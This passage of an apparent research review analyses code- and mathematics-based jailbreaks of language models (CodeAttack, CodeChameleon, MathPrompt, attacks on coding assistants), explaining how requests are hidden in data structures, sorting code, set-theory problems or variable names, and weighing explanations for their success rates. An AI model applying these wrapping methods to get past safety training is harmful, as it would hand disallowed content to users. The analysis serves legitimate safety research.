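Using comments for the decoding step reduced the attack success rate on three of the four models. Claude Instant tended to add ethical steps to its answer, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 often replaced the harmful request with a harmless one. In one case, a request for a fake news article that might cause panic became a request for healthy eating habits. A keyword judge would probably count these answers as successful attacks.

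The result was less consistent with a queue. Replacing the function with a comment reduced the ASR on GPT-4 from 32% to 4%, but on Claude 2 only from 36% to 34%, a difference of one request. The output list had a more consistent effect, at least with strings, where all four models were more vulnerable when they had a list to fill. The largest difference was on Claude Instant, where the ASR was 42% with a comment and 92% with a list.

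Changing the programming language affected Claude 2 most, raising its ASR from 24% in Python to 74% in Go. Go makes up a much smaller share of public code collections than Python. Ren and colleagues inferred that safety training carries over less well to less popular languages.

The paper's C++ figures make this explanation hard to accept for Claude 2. The paper lists C++ with Python among the popular languages, yet switching from Python to C++ already raised the ASR to 72%. Switching from C++ to the rarer Go added only one more successful request out of 50. The explanation fits GPT-4 better, since its ASR was similar for Python and C++ and higher for Go.

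The translations may have changed more than the language. The published Go program sends the request through a channel, which passes data between concurrently running parts of a program. If the Python version handled the string more simply, the two versions differed in both language and complexity. Liang and colleagues found no similar advantage for rarer languages with their own attack on Llama 3.3 70B. The attack's ASR was 98% in Python, Julia and Java and 96% in Go. Rates this close to 100% could hide a difference, but the attack needed slightly fewer attempts in Python than in the other three languages.

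### A harmless sorting routine

Ren and colleagues also suggested that CodeAttack works because a model learning to program acquires a bias towards completing code correctly, which takes priority over avoiding harm. They called this a "misaligned bias". A model with this bias might detect a harmful purpose and still finish the program, much as a model can be pushed into continuing an answer that begins with agreement.

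Ren and colleagues tested the idea by placing a harmless program before the wrapper. They used quicksort, a sorting algorithm common in programming courses and code collections. Adding it raised the ASR from 36% to 54% on Claude 2 and from 32% to 42% on GPT-4. When they added it to plain-language requests, the ASR stayed at 0% on both models. The researchers took this as support for a completion bias, since familiar code should bring the prompt closer to what the models learned during code training.

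The increases amount to nine requests for Claude 2 and five for GPT-4. If the runs with and without quicksort were independent samples of 50, the 95% margin of error on the Claude 2 difference would be about 19 points, slightly more than the observed 18. But both runs used the same requests, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if nine answers became harmful and none became safe. The paper gives only the totals, so readers can't tell whether that happened.

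A larger sample would show whether the effect is real, but not what causes it. The extra code makes the whole prompt less like the ordinary requests in safety training, so an explanation based on distance from that training also predicts an increase. Quicksort might equally have drawn attention away from the harmful part by making the prompt longer. Ren and colleagues could have tested this by adding harmless prose to the wrapper, but they didn't. The plain-language control can't rule it out either, because a small change can't be detected in requests that a model refuses every time.

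### Completion bias or distance from the safety data

The simpler explanation is that these prompts are unlike the safety training data, since it assumes only the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues had already proposed. The way developers teach refusal gives this explanation some support. Many use preference pairs, each consisting of an answer the model should prefer and one it should avoid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal in natural language. The training data therefore contdains many refusals written as sentences and perhaps few safe responses written inside a program.

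Neither 2024 paper measured how far its prompts were from the safety data, which is a weakness of the distance explanation. Almost any change that makes a prompt look more like code can count as increasing that distance, so the explanation is difficult to disprove. Ren and colleagues did make a specific prediction about rare programming languages, but the Claude 2 results mostly contradicted it.

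Some of their other results fit a completion bias well, at least for the stronger models. When they showed each model its own CodeAttack outputs in their original code form and asked whether the content was harmful, the November version of GPT-4 flagged 72% and Claude 2 flagged 68%. The GPT-4 judge had counted 86% of each model's outputs as harmful. Both models could evidently detect most of the harm in programs they had written when asked to look for it.

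GPT-3.5 was much worse at this. It flagged 40% of its outputs when they were in code form and 84% once the researchers had extracted the text, the same share as the judge. The code format therefore seems to have hidden much of the harm from GPT-3.5, as the distance explanation predicts. But these tests used completed answers, which reveal more than the wrapped requests did, so a model that can identify harm in a finished program may not have recognised it in the request.

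Two later results from Liang and colleagues limit how much of the effect either explanation can attribute to code alone. When they sent GPT-4o their unfinished programs without any instruction, the ASR was 36%. Adding a bare instruction to complete the code raised it to 40%, a difference of two requests if the test used 50. The instruction added little, though an unfinished program may itself imply a request to complete it. They also removed the comments and similar English notes from older wrappers, which reduced CodeAttack's ASR to between 0% and 8% on three models. CodeAttack's instructions to the model are in those comments, so removing them probably left a program whose purpose was unclear.

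The evidence is therefore stronger for a gap in safety training than for a separate completion bias, although the self-evaluation results make it unlikely that failure to recognize harmful requests explains everything. A better test would give a model the same wrapped program twice, asking it once to complete the code and once to explain what the completed code would do. If completion bias were the main cause, the model should produce harmful content much more often when completing the code. To test whether code training creates this bias, researchers would need to compare models that share the same starting point but have received different amounts of code training.

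## Were stronger coding models more vulnerable? The 2024 evidence

CodeAttack tested both Llama 2 70B and Code Llama 70B, a model from the same family with further training on program code. When requests were stored as strings, the attack success rate was 93% on Code Llama and 40% on Llama 2. This 53-point gap is the most striking evidence in the early 2024 papers that models better at programming are easier to jailbreak with code, but the two models differ in more than their coding ability, and the papers' other figures are much less consistent.

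### What the two papers claimed

Ren and colleagues wrote that a more powerful model "does not necessarily lead to better safety behavior". Despite their size, GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave harmful answers at least 80% of the time when the request was in a stack, and Llama 2 70B was more vulnerable than Llama 2 7B. Code Llama 70B was also vulnerable despite its coding skill. Based on its result with strings, they suggested that fine-tuning a model for a particular domain might increase the risks in that domain. This is narrower than claiming that every gain in coding ability makes a model less safe.

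Lv and colleagues claimed more broadly that models with greater coding ability are more susceptible to CodeChameleon. Their evidence was that the attack worked better on GPT and Llama 2 models than on Vicuna. They cited TRACE, a 2023 benchmark by some of the same researchers, which found Vicuna weaker at code, but didn't measure coding ability themselves. They also argued that larger models have better coding skills, which could make them more likely to comply with a code-style request if their safety training doesn't cover it.

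### Related models under CodeAttack

The table shows the stronger model's ASR minus the weaker model's, in percentage points, for pairs of related models in the CodeAttack results. A positive number means the stronger model was more vulnerable.

| Stronger model compared with weaker model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 70B and Llama 2 70B | +53 | +3 | +12 |
| Llama 2 70B and Llama 2 7B | +7 | +2 | +16 |
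| GPT-4 (June 2023) and GPT-3.5 | −72 | −64 | −4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) and GPT-3.5 | −82 | −60 | −3 |
| Claude 2 and Claude Instant 1 | −65 | −51 | 0 |

The Llama results support the claim in every column, but the GPT and Claude results contradict it, often by a wide margin. With strings, CodeAttack succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 22% on the June version of GPT-4. It succeeded 89% of the time on Claude Instant and 24% on Claude 2. The results from those two families alone would suggest that stronger models were far safer.

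Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. If each ASR came from an independent sample of 520 requests, a difference of 4 points or less would be within the 95% margin of error. The differences in both Llama comparisons with queues are that small. Llama 2 70B's ASR with a queue was 90%, so Code Llama's could not have been much higher.

Coding scores make the claim harder to defend. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) compared models on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions from descriptions. Code Llama 70B Instruct, the version in the CodeAttack experiments, solved 67.8% of the problems on its first attempt, GPT-4 solved 67.0% and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%. Code Llama and GPT-4 were about equally good at this kind of programming, yet their ASRs with strings were 93% and 22%. GPT-3.5 was clearly worse at programming and had an ASR of 94%. The GPT-4 score comes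 from OpenAI's report and may not belong to either version that CodeAttack tested, but a small change in the score wouldn't change this conclusion.

None of this proves that capability protects a model. OpenAI and Anthropic may have improved their safety training while making their models more capable, and the CodeAttack results can't separate the effects of the two changes. The comparison between Code Llama and Llama 2 has the same problem.

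### Code Llama and Llama 2 Chat had different safety training

Meta built Code Llama 70B from the base version of Llama 2, not the chat model. The base model had been pretrained but had no safety training, so Code Llama had no safety training to lose while learning to program. It trained on another trillion tokens, most of them code, and then went through a stage devoted mainly to Python. Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests only after these stages.

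*Llama 2* (2023) describes a different process for the chat model, with three stages of safety training. Meta first fine-tuned the model on adversarial prompts paired with safe answers. It then trained a separate reward model to score safety and used those scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Finally, it added a safety instruction before prompts, collected the more careful answers this produced, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

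The training data for Code Llama Instruct included the instruction set Meta had collected for Llama 2, with examples of helpful and safe answers, and about 14,000 programming questions with solutions that had passed automatic tests. Rozière and colleagues say the Llama 2 examples allowed Code Llama to inherit Llama 2's safety properties. They describe fine-tuning on existing examples rather than a new round of reinforcement learning. They also report that longer fine-tuning tended to reduce coding performance because the data emphasized safety. That would give a company selling a programming model a reason to stop fine-tuning early.

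The 53-point gap could therefore come from the additional code, the simpler safety training, or both. Ren and colleagues mention only the code when they explain the result.

Meta's own researchers had already raised the possibility of weaker safety training in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023). They gave seven Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT models 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, all in ordinary English. They generated three answers to each request and used a refusal check and two language models to decide whether the answers would help an attacker. In a hand check of 465 answers, 94% of those the automatic method had marked as helpful to an attacker really were, and the method had found 84% of all the helpful answers. The Code Llama models complied more often than the Llama 2 models. The researchers suggested that the Code Llama models' coding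 ability made them more able to comply, and that they had possibly received "less safety conditioning".

That study predates Code Llama 70B. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) found that Code Llama 70B Instruct refused to help with cyberattacks at a rate close to that of other leading models, while the earlier, smaller Code Llama models were still more compliant. A generally low refusal rate is therefore a poor explanation for the 93% ASR, at least if responses to cybersecurity requests are representative of responses to other disallowed requests.

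Two results in the CodeAttack paper also suggest that Code Llama 70B's weakness was specific to code. Ren and colleagues didn't publish a plain-language baseline for it, but they did try a role-play prompt from Yuan and colleagues' cipher study. The prompt includes unsafe examples and leaves the request in ordinary language. It succeeded on 4% of requests to Code Llama 70B and none to Llama 2 70B. The researchers also extracted the text from the programs the models produced under CodeAttack and had each model judge its own. Code Llama often declined to evaluate such text at all, which was the main reason it flagged only 6% as harmful.

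The mismatched generalization account fits well with a model that avoids even grading harmful prose but writes it inside a program. But when the same outputs were still in code form, Code Llama flagged 98% of them as harmful, while the GPT-4 judge flagged 86%. Ren and colleagues think Code Llama was overreacting to sensitive words. It could evidently react to those words inside a program when grading it, so the instruction to complete the code may have mattered as well as the format.

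### Vicuna and model size under CodeChameleon

CodeChameleon's attack success rate was 84.8% on GPT-3.5 and 86.6% on GPT-4. On the Llama 2 chat models, it was 86.5% at 7 billion parameters, 76.2% at 13 billion and 74.5% at 70 billion. The two Vicuna models had the lowest rates, 68.7% and 65.4%. Lv and colleagues attribute these lower rates to Vicuna's weaker coding ability, which is plausible because their prompt requires the model to follow a decoding function and fill in a class.

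But Vicuna was hardly a safe model. Three attacks that automatically search for effective prompts succeeded on it 90% to 98% of the time, while their highest rate on any Llama 2 model was 65.6%. If Vicuna seldom refused anything, its lower ASR under CodeChameleon would mostly reflect requests it failed to understand or programs it failed to complete. That would show that this wrapper needs some coding ability to work, but not that better coding makes a model less likely to refuse.

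The finding may not be reliable either, since Zhou and colleagues' EasyJailbreak experiment did not reproduce it.

The results by model size go against the idea that better coding skills bring more risk. The ASR fell 12 points from the smallest to the largest Llama 2 model, about three times the 95% margin of error for 820 requests, although Lv and colleagues say that it did not fall significantly as models grew. The differences between the two GPT models and between the two Vicuna models are within that margin. When the Llama 2 results are divided by scrambling rule, the ASR fell with each increase in model size for three of the four rules, with the largest fall for reversed requests, from 70.7% to 46.2%. For the rule that puts the odd-numbered words first, it rose from 73.5% to 85.5% and then fell to 71.0%.

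The November version of GPT-4 shows how much the ranking depends on the wrapper. It was the most vulnerable of the seven models in the CodeChameleon experiment and the least vulnerable of the eight that CodeAttack tested with string-based prompts. The studies used different judges and CodeChameleon's prompt discouraged refusals, so their attack success rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, a single scale of coding ability seems unlikely to predict both results.

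### Comprehension and refusal as separate factors

Part of the confusion arises because an ASR combines two things. The model has to work out what the wrapped request asks for, and it has to answer instead of refusing. Suppose that a model never gives the harmful answer to a request it hasn't understood, and always gives it to a request that it understands and doesn't refuse. Then

ASR = P(comprehends) × P(does not refuse, given comprehension).

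The next table applies this formula to three imaginary models. The numbers are invented.

| Imaginary model | P(comprehends) | P(does not refuse, given comprehension) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The intermediate model refuses 20% of the requests it understands, compared with 10% for the weak model, but its attack success rate (ASR) is higher because it understands nearly twice as many requests. The strong model understands slightly more requests than the intermediate one but refuses 70% of them, so its ASR is lower than the weak model's. Vulnerability therefore rises and then falls with capability, even though each more capable model refuses a larger share of the requests it understands.

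Vulnerability rises with capability from the weak to the intermediate models, then falls from the intermediate to the strong ones. Studies that tested different parts of this range could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the models tested.

Better comprehension can also raise the ASR only so far, because a model can't understand more than 100% of requests. If the intermediate model understood every request and refused at the same rate, its ASR would rise only from 76% to 80%. Once a model can read a wrapper reliably, almost any further change in its ASR has to come from a change in how often it refuses. Better comprehension could raise the ASR again with a more difficult wrapper, since the same model might understand only half of those requests.

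The formula simplifies real experiments, in which a model may misunderstand a request and still write something the judge counts as harmful, or understand it and give a useless answer. The formula is most helpful for checking whether comprehension alone could explain a difference between two models.

### Llama 2 and GPT-4 in the two-factor model

With CodeAttack, the ASR on Llama 2 7B fell from 88% when requests were in a queue to 54% when they were in a stack. If the model refused the same share of the requests it understood in both cases, the whole fall came from comprehension, and it understood only about 61% as many requests in a stack as in a queue (54/88). This agrees with Ren and colleagues' observation that smaller models often misread the stack. They also argue that safety training works less well on harmful requests in a stack. If so, the model would have refused a smaller share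 of the stack requests it understood, and its comprehension must have fallen even further to produce an ASR of 54%.

The same calculation gives 78% for Llama 2 70B and 91% for GPT-3.5. These three models rank in the same order on HumanEval, where the base versions of Llama 2 solved 12.2% and 30.5% of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%. Code Llama 70B is a slight exception, at 88% despite its higher coding score. The larger Llama 2 model's extra vulnerability to the stack seems to come mostly from understanding more requests, the kind of effect Lv and colleagues had in mind.

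On the strongest models, switching from a queue to a stack raised the attack success rate from 28% to 80% (the June version of GPT-4) and from 36% to 84% (Claude 2). Better comprehension can't explain the rise, because a stack is no easier to read than a queue. These models must have refused far fewer of the requests they understood, so the stack seems to have made the harmful request harder for them to recognize.

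A better ability to read difficult programs also explains very little of the gap between Code Llama and Llama 2 on string inputs. The string contains the whole request as an ordinary sentence, which Llama 2 70B could presumably read. Code Llama's higher ASR must therefore come mainly from refusing less often, which brings the question back to how Meta trained the two models.

CodeChameleon allows a more direct estimate because Lv and colleagues measured how often the Llama 2 models recovered the meaning of a scrambled request. The table averages their results across the four scrambling rules. The last column is the ASR divided by the share of requests recovered, which roughly estimates how often a model answered a request it had understood.

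| Llama 2 chat model | Meaning recovered | ASR | ASR ÷ meaning recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.8% | 76.6% | 0.83 |
| 13B | 90.0% | 73.8% | 0.82 |
| 70B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 0.69 |

All three model sizes understood almost the same share of requests, probably because CodeChameleon supplies the decoding function. The largest model answered a smaller share of the requests it understood. CodeAttack leaves the model to write the decoding function, so size can help more with understanding requests. This could explain why the 70-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter model to CodeChameleon but more vulnerable to the stack version of CodeAttack.

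The explanation is incomplete, because Llama 2 70B was also 7 points more vulnerable with strings, which both models could presumably read. The estimates in the last column also assume that the harmful answers came from correctly recovered requests, but the paper doesn't report whether they did. CodeChameleon's judge didn't require answers to be useful, so some of them may have contained nothing useful.

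Vulnerability rose and then fell with model size in one real example, although it involves ciphers. When Lv and colleagues ran Yuan and colleagues' cipher method on the Llama 2 models, the ASR was 16.2% for the smallest, 23.3% for the middle one and 8.6% for the largest. The smallest model may have had trouble reading the ciphers, and the largest may have refused more often. Lv and colleagues don't report how well the models understood the ciphers, so there could be another cause.

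### How decoding improves in newer models

More recent evidence on comprehension comes from a May 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that stronger Claude models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's average accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1% when jailbroken, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort fell only from 92.4% to 87.3%.

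To find out why, the researchers examined transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the same questions. Success at decoding the jailbreak correlated strongly with answering correctly (*r* = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode four encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. The stronger models lost almost no accuracy on questions in Base64 or Morse code, but some of the more elaborate ciphers remained difficult for every model. The two-factor model would predict roughly this pattern for comprehension, with each encoding becoming easy at some level of capability and harder ones still leaving room for improvement.

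Models that understood the request could still have trouble answering it. Haiku 4.5 lost about 30% to 40% of its normal accuracy on each of the five benchmarks. The loss had no clear relation to how much reasoning a benchmark required, which suggests that Haiku often failed before it could start on the question. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models lost more on the benchmarks that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak may compete with the reasoning needed for the answer, but they didn't test this, and five benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern. In a preliminary experiment with longer research tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced the scores of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions.

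The study can't settle the 2024 claim about coding models because it is about ciphers and answer quality, not code wrappers. Nineteen of its 28 jailbreaks used ciphers. A few others contained programming elements, but none is described as asking the model to complete an unfinished function or class. All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers expect other model families to behave similarly but didn't test them.

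The benchmark questions were also harmless, and the study measured lost accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak could get past Anthropic's safeguards. Its results are therefore about comprehension, the first factor, and about the quality of the answers that follow. A newer model that understands nearly every wrapped request could still have a low ASR if it refused most of the harmful ones, like the strong model in the invented example.

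## September 2024: requests restated as symbolic mathematics

CodeAttack and CodeChameleon relied on a model's skill at programming. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics* (Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues, 2024), also presented as a poster at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, relies on skill at mathematics instead. Its wrapper, MathPrompt, restates a request as a mathematics problem and raised the average share of harmful answers from about 1% to 73.6%. The models tested differed widely in mathematical ability, so the results offer another way to check whether more skilled models are easier to jailbreak.

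### Sets, operations and predicates

MathPrompt takes its vocabulary from three branches of mathematics. The table shows how each would represent part of the request "List the steps for baking bread".

| Branch | What it represents | In the bread request |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Things and actions | *K*, the actions possible in a kitchen, and *D* ⊂ *K*, those that involve flour, water, yeast or dough |
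| Abstract algebra | The order of the steps | *d*₂ ∘ *d*₁, meaning "do *d*₁, then *d*₂" |
| Symbolic logic | Conditions and goals | *R*(*x*), "*x* has risen", and *L*(*x*), "*x* is a baked loaf" |

The sets don't specify the order of the actions, so MathPrompt also uses groups, a concept from abstract algebra. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into another member. One member, the identity, leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. In a kitchen, the operation would be doing one thing after another, and the identity would be doing nothing. Order matters, since kneading then baking gives a different result from baking then kneading.

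*R* and *L* are predicates, statements that are true or false of a particular thing. If *s* is the pile of ingredients at the start, the problem might ask for actions *d*₁, …, *dₙ* in *D* such that

*R*((*dₙ*₋₁ ∘ ⋯ ∘ *d*₁)(*s*)) ∧ *L*((*dₙ* ∘ ⋯ ∘ *d*₁)(*s*)).

The sign ∧ means "and". In words, the dough must have risen before the last action and must be a baked loaf after it.

The kitchen actions don't really form a group, since baking can't be undone and so has no inverse. This hardly affects the wrapper, because the model doesn't need theorems about groups to solve the problem. It only has to find actions that fit the definitions.

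Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4o as the helper model. GPT-4o's own safety training did not stop it from rewriting the harmful requests.

### Why the prompt asks for a real-world example

A purely mathematical solution would usually be harmless, because the model could prove that a suitable sequence of actions exists, or call the actions *d*₁ to *d*₄, without saying what they are. MathPrompt therefore includes an instruction to solve the problem and illustrate the solution with a real-world example. For the bread problem, the example amounts to a recipe, because it has to explain what the symbols stand for, such as *d*₁ being mixing the flour, water and yeast and *d*₂ being kneading for ten minutes.

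The empty list in CodeAttack had a similar purpose, but it kept the answer inside a program, while MathPrompt's example can be ordinary prose. MathPrompt's success is a little surprising because GPT-4 usually refused Base64 requests when it could answer in ordinary text. MathPrompt may work because the answer begins with mathematics, so the model has already written definitions and a solution before it reaches the example. This is only a guess, since Bethany and colleagues did not examine where in an answer refusals occurred.

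Bethany and colleagues don't report results without the request for an example. Their 2024 experiment compared the complete wrapper with the plain request, so it can't separate the effects of the notation, the rewriting and the instruction. Zhang and colleagues call a similar instruction "critical" in their 2026 study, which found that the helper model's rewriting mattered more than the notation. Bethany and colleagues attribute their result to safety training that doesn't generalise to mathematical inputs. But an ordinary-looking instruction to give an example could also create competing objectives, as "Complete this function" may do in a code wrapper.

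### 120 requests and 11 models

The test used 120 harmful questions that other researchers had collected. About 80% came from existing sources, including AdvBench, and human experts had written the rest. Bethany and colleagues had each model always choose the most likely next token, which kept randomness low.

HarmBench's trained classifier labeled the answers, counting one as harmful only if its content was unambiguous, more than minimal and related to the original request. While developing HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues tested classifiers on difficult cases, including answers that began with a refusal and then complied, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. None of those cases resembles a mathematical solution with an example attached, so the classifier needed a separate check on such answers.

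Bethany and colleagues compared the classifier with human judgement on 100 randomly chosen answers and found 87% agreement. They don't say how many of the 13 disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses. If the sample was representative, the true average ASR would be between about 61% (all false alarms) and about 87% (all misses), far above the unwrapped baseline of about 1%. The check is less useful for comparing models, because a random sample of 100 would include only about eight answers from each of the 13 sets of results.

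Those 13 sets came from 11 models, although the paper describes them as 13 LLMs. Google lets developers adjust the safety filter on its Gemini models, so the researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash at two settings. The default blocks content the filter considers at least moderately likely to be unsafe, and the other blocks nothing. Counting each Gemini model once, at its default setting, gives an average ASR of 73.5%, so the double counting hardly affects the main result.

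Bethany and colleagues concluded that the safety settings made little difference. Removing the filter raised the attack success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74.2% to 75.0%, or one more request out of 120. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the rate rose from 65.8% to 73.3%, or nine more requests. The default filter therefore seems to have stopped only about one in ten of the harmful answers that Flash would otherwise have given.

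All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the set-theory wrapper on newer models, using different requests and a different judge. The ASR was 27.7% on GPT-5 and 67.3% on Gemini 3 Flash.

### Mathematical ability and vulnerability

Bethany and colleagues saw no clear correlation between a model's size or claimed capability and its resistance to MathPrompt. They didn't compare attack success rates with a measure of mathematical ability, but published scores on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems, allow a rough comparison. The MATH scores below for GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku come from Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*. The rest come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a collection of test results for many companies' models. The attack success rates for Gemini are for the default safety setting.

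| Model | MATH score (%) | MathPrompt ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.4 | 67.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.0 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.5 | 74.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.1 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 42.5 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38.9 | 87.5 |

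The correlation between the two columns is 0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out Claude 3 Haiku raises it to 0.43, but with only ten models, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance. The MATH scores are also not strictly comparable, because the companies tested their models differently and the GPT-4 score may be for an earlier version. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 67.7% instead of 58.5%, but using that figure leaves the overall correlation at 0.03.

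The relationship between MATH score and vulnerability ran in opposite directions for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Among OpenAI's, GPT-4o had the highest MATH score and the highest attack success rate (ASR), 85.0%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0613) had the lowest of both, with an ASR of 66.7%. Among Anthropic's, the most vulnerable was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model with the lowest MATH score in the table. Claude 3 Opus, a much stronger model, had an ASR nearly 22 points lower.

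These gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error for a difference between two models is about 11 points if their results are independent. Many of the other differences could be due to chance. Eight of the 11 models have ASRs between 65.8% and 75.8%, so their exact order means little. The OpenAI pattern is also less consistent than its two extremes suggest, because GPT-4o mini had a lower MATH score than GPT-4 Turbo but an ASR 10 points higher.

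GPT-4o's result is further complicated because GPT-4o wrote the problems. It may have interpreted them more easily than other models did, or it may have been less likely to refuse requests phrased in its own style. Bethany and colleagues could have checked this by repeating the test with another company's model writing the problems.

Claude 3 Haiku's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that mathematical skill makes a model vulnerable. Under the two-factor model, Haiku must have understood at least 87.5% of the encoded requests, even though it solved only 38.9% of the MATH problems. Reading a MathPrompt problem evidently takes much less mathematical ability than solving a competition problem. Claude 3 Opus presumably understood the requests at least as well as Haiku, so its ASR was probably lower because it refused more often or gave examples that the judge didn't consider harmful.

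In Anthropic's addendum, the four Claude models refused openly toxic requests at fairly similar rates, from 90.0% for Haiku to 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They differed much more on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look unsafe. Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly refused 36.6% of these and Haiku 33.1%, compared with 8.3% for Opus and 1.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku were also the two models most vulnerable to MathPrompt.

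One might expect this if Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet relied more on alarming words and less on the meaning of the whole request. They would then refuse harmless questions containing such words and answer harmful ones that a helper model had rewritten without them. Four models from one company are too few to establish this explanation, but it accounts for the Anthropic results better than mathematical ability does.

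In a larger comparison, Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and also concluded that robustness was independent of model size. However, size is only a rough guide to a model's ability.

### The embedding test

Bethany and colleagues proposed that mathematical encoding changes how a model perceives a request, so that its safety mechanisms misclassify the harmful content or overlook it. They looked for evidence in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. A common way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity,

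cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *u* · *v* multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Between the plain requests and their mathematical versions, the average was 0.2705. The researchers also plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar items close together, and the two kinds of prompt formed clearly separate clusters.

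From this they concluded that MathPrompt "fundamentally alters" how the language model represents a request. But the embeddings came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a separate model that was not one of the 11 targets. It has six layers and about 22.7 million parameters, according to priyaganesh2050's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a copy of the model. Llama 3.1 70B has roughly 3,000 times as many parameters, and it may represent two texts as the same request even when the small model's embeddings of them are far apart.

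The small model, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, is also an awkward choice for long mathematical prompts. Its Hugging Face page describes it as an encoder for sentences and short paragraphs, and by default it cuts off input after 256 word pieces. If an encoded problem was longer, its embedding left out the end.

Even with a better embedding model, the analysis would need harmless requests for comparison. The set theory version of "List the steps for baking bread" would probably also look quite different from the original, because one is mathematics and the other is a short English sentence. If harmless requests move just as far, low similarity mostly reflects the change in format and can't explain why a model fails to refuse. Bethany and colleagues also don't report whether the requests with the lowest similarity succeeded most often, as one might expect from their explanation.

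The attack results show that the mathematical versions kept much of the requests' meaning. The classifier required answers to be related to the original request, and most were, so the target models must usually have identified the subject of the mathematics. They may still have failed to recognize the harm, but later work by Zhao and colleagues on other jailbreaks shows that a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

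Llama 3.1 70B would have allowed a more direct test of Bethany and colleagues' explanation, because Meta publishes its weights, which lets researchers read its internal activations. They could compare the activations for harmful and harmless requests, each written in plain English and in mathematical form. If the signal for harmfulness disappeared in the mathematical versions, that would support the explanation. If the signal remained but the model still answered, the failure would lie between detecting harm and refusing.

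## From chat prompts to coding assistants and agents, 2024 to 2026

Researchers tested the early 2024 wrappers on general language models, which receive half-written programs as one kind of message among many. A coding assistant's main job is to finish programs, and much of its model's input comes from the files in a programmer's project. Newer products, called coding agents, can also edit those files and run the resulting code. Studies of these products have defined a successful attack in several ways, ranging from the model not refusing to the model producing a harmful program that runs, so the same success rate may describe a much less serious failure in one study than in another.

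### What a completion tool reads

A code completion tool works inside an editor and suggests the next lines as the programmer types. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, divide this process into four steps. The tool collects code from the project, prepares it as input, gets a suggestion from a language model, then checks and formats it. GitHub Copilot, one of the most widely used tools, drew on the current file's name and all its code, as well as code from other files in the same project.

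A request can reach a coding assistant without anyone typing it into a chat box. "List the steps for baking bread" could become the name of a file or variable, or part of a function in a second file. Coding assistants also have to show suggestions almost immediately, which Cheng and colleagues argue leaves little time for safety checks.

They tested Copilot, Amazon Q and three general models with 80 disallowed requests, which GPT-4 had written based on OpenAI's usage policy. There were 20 requests in each of four categories: illegal content, hate speech, pornography and other harmful content. They ran the tests five times, extracted the completed code and had GPT-4 judge whether it broke the policy.

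Their simple wrapper turned the request into a variable name and left the tool to complete the value. Their complex wrapper split the request across several variables, rejoined them, and added comments and other ordinary program elements. The table gives ASRs as percentages, with a dash for tests the researchers did not run.

| Wrapper | Copilot | Amazon Q | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
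| Request in the file name | 72.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Request in another file | 52.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Simple | 99.4 | 46.3 | 68.3 | 23.8 | 36.5 |
| Intricate | 41.3 | 22.3 | 33.8 | 16.3 | 41.3 |
| CodeAttack, adapted for the tools | 40.0 | 1.3 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

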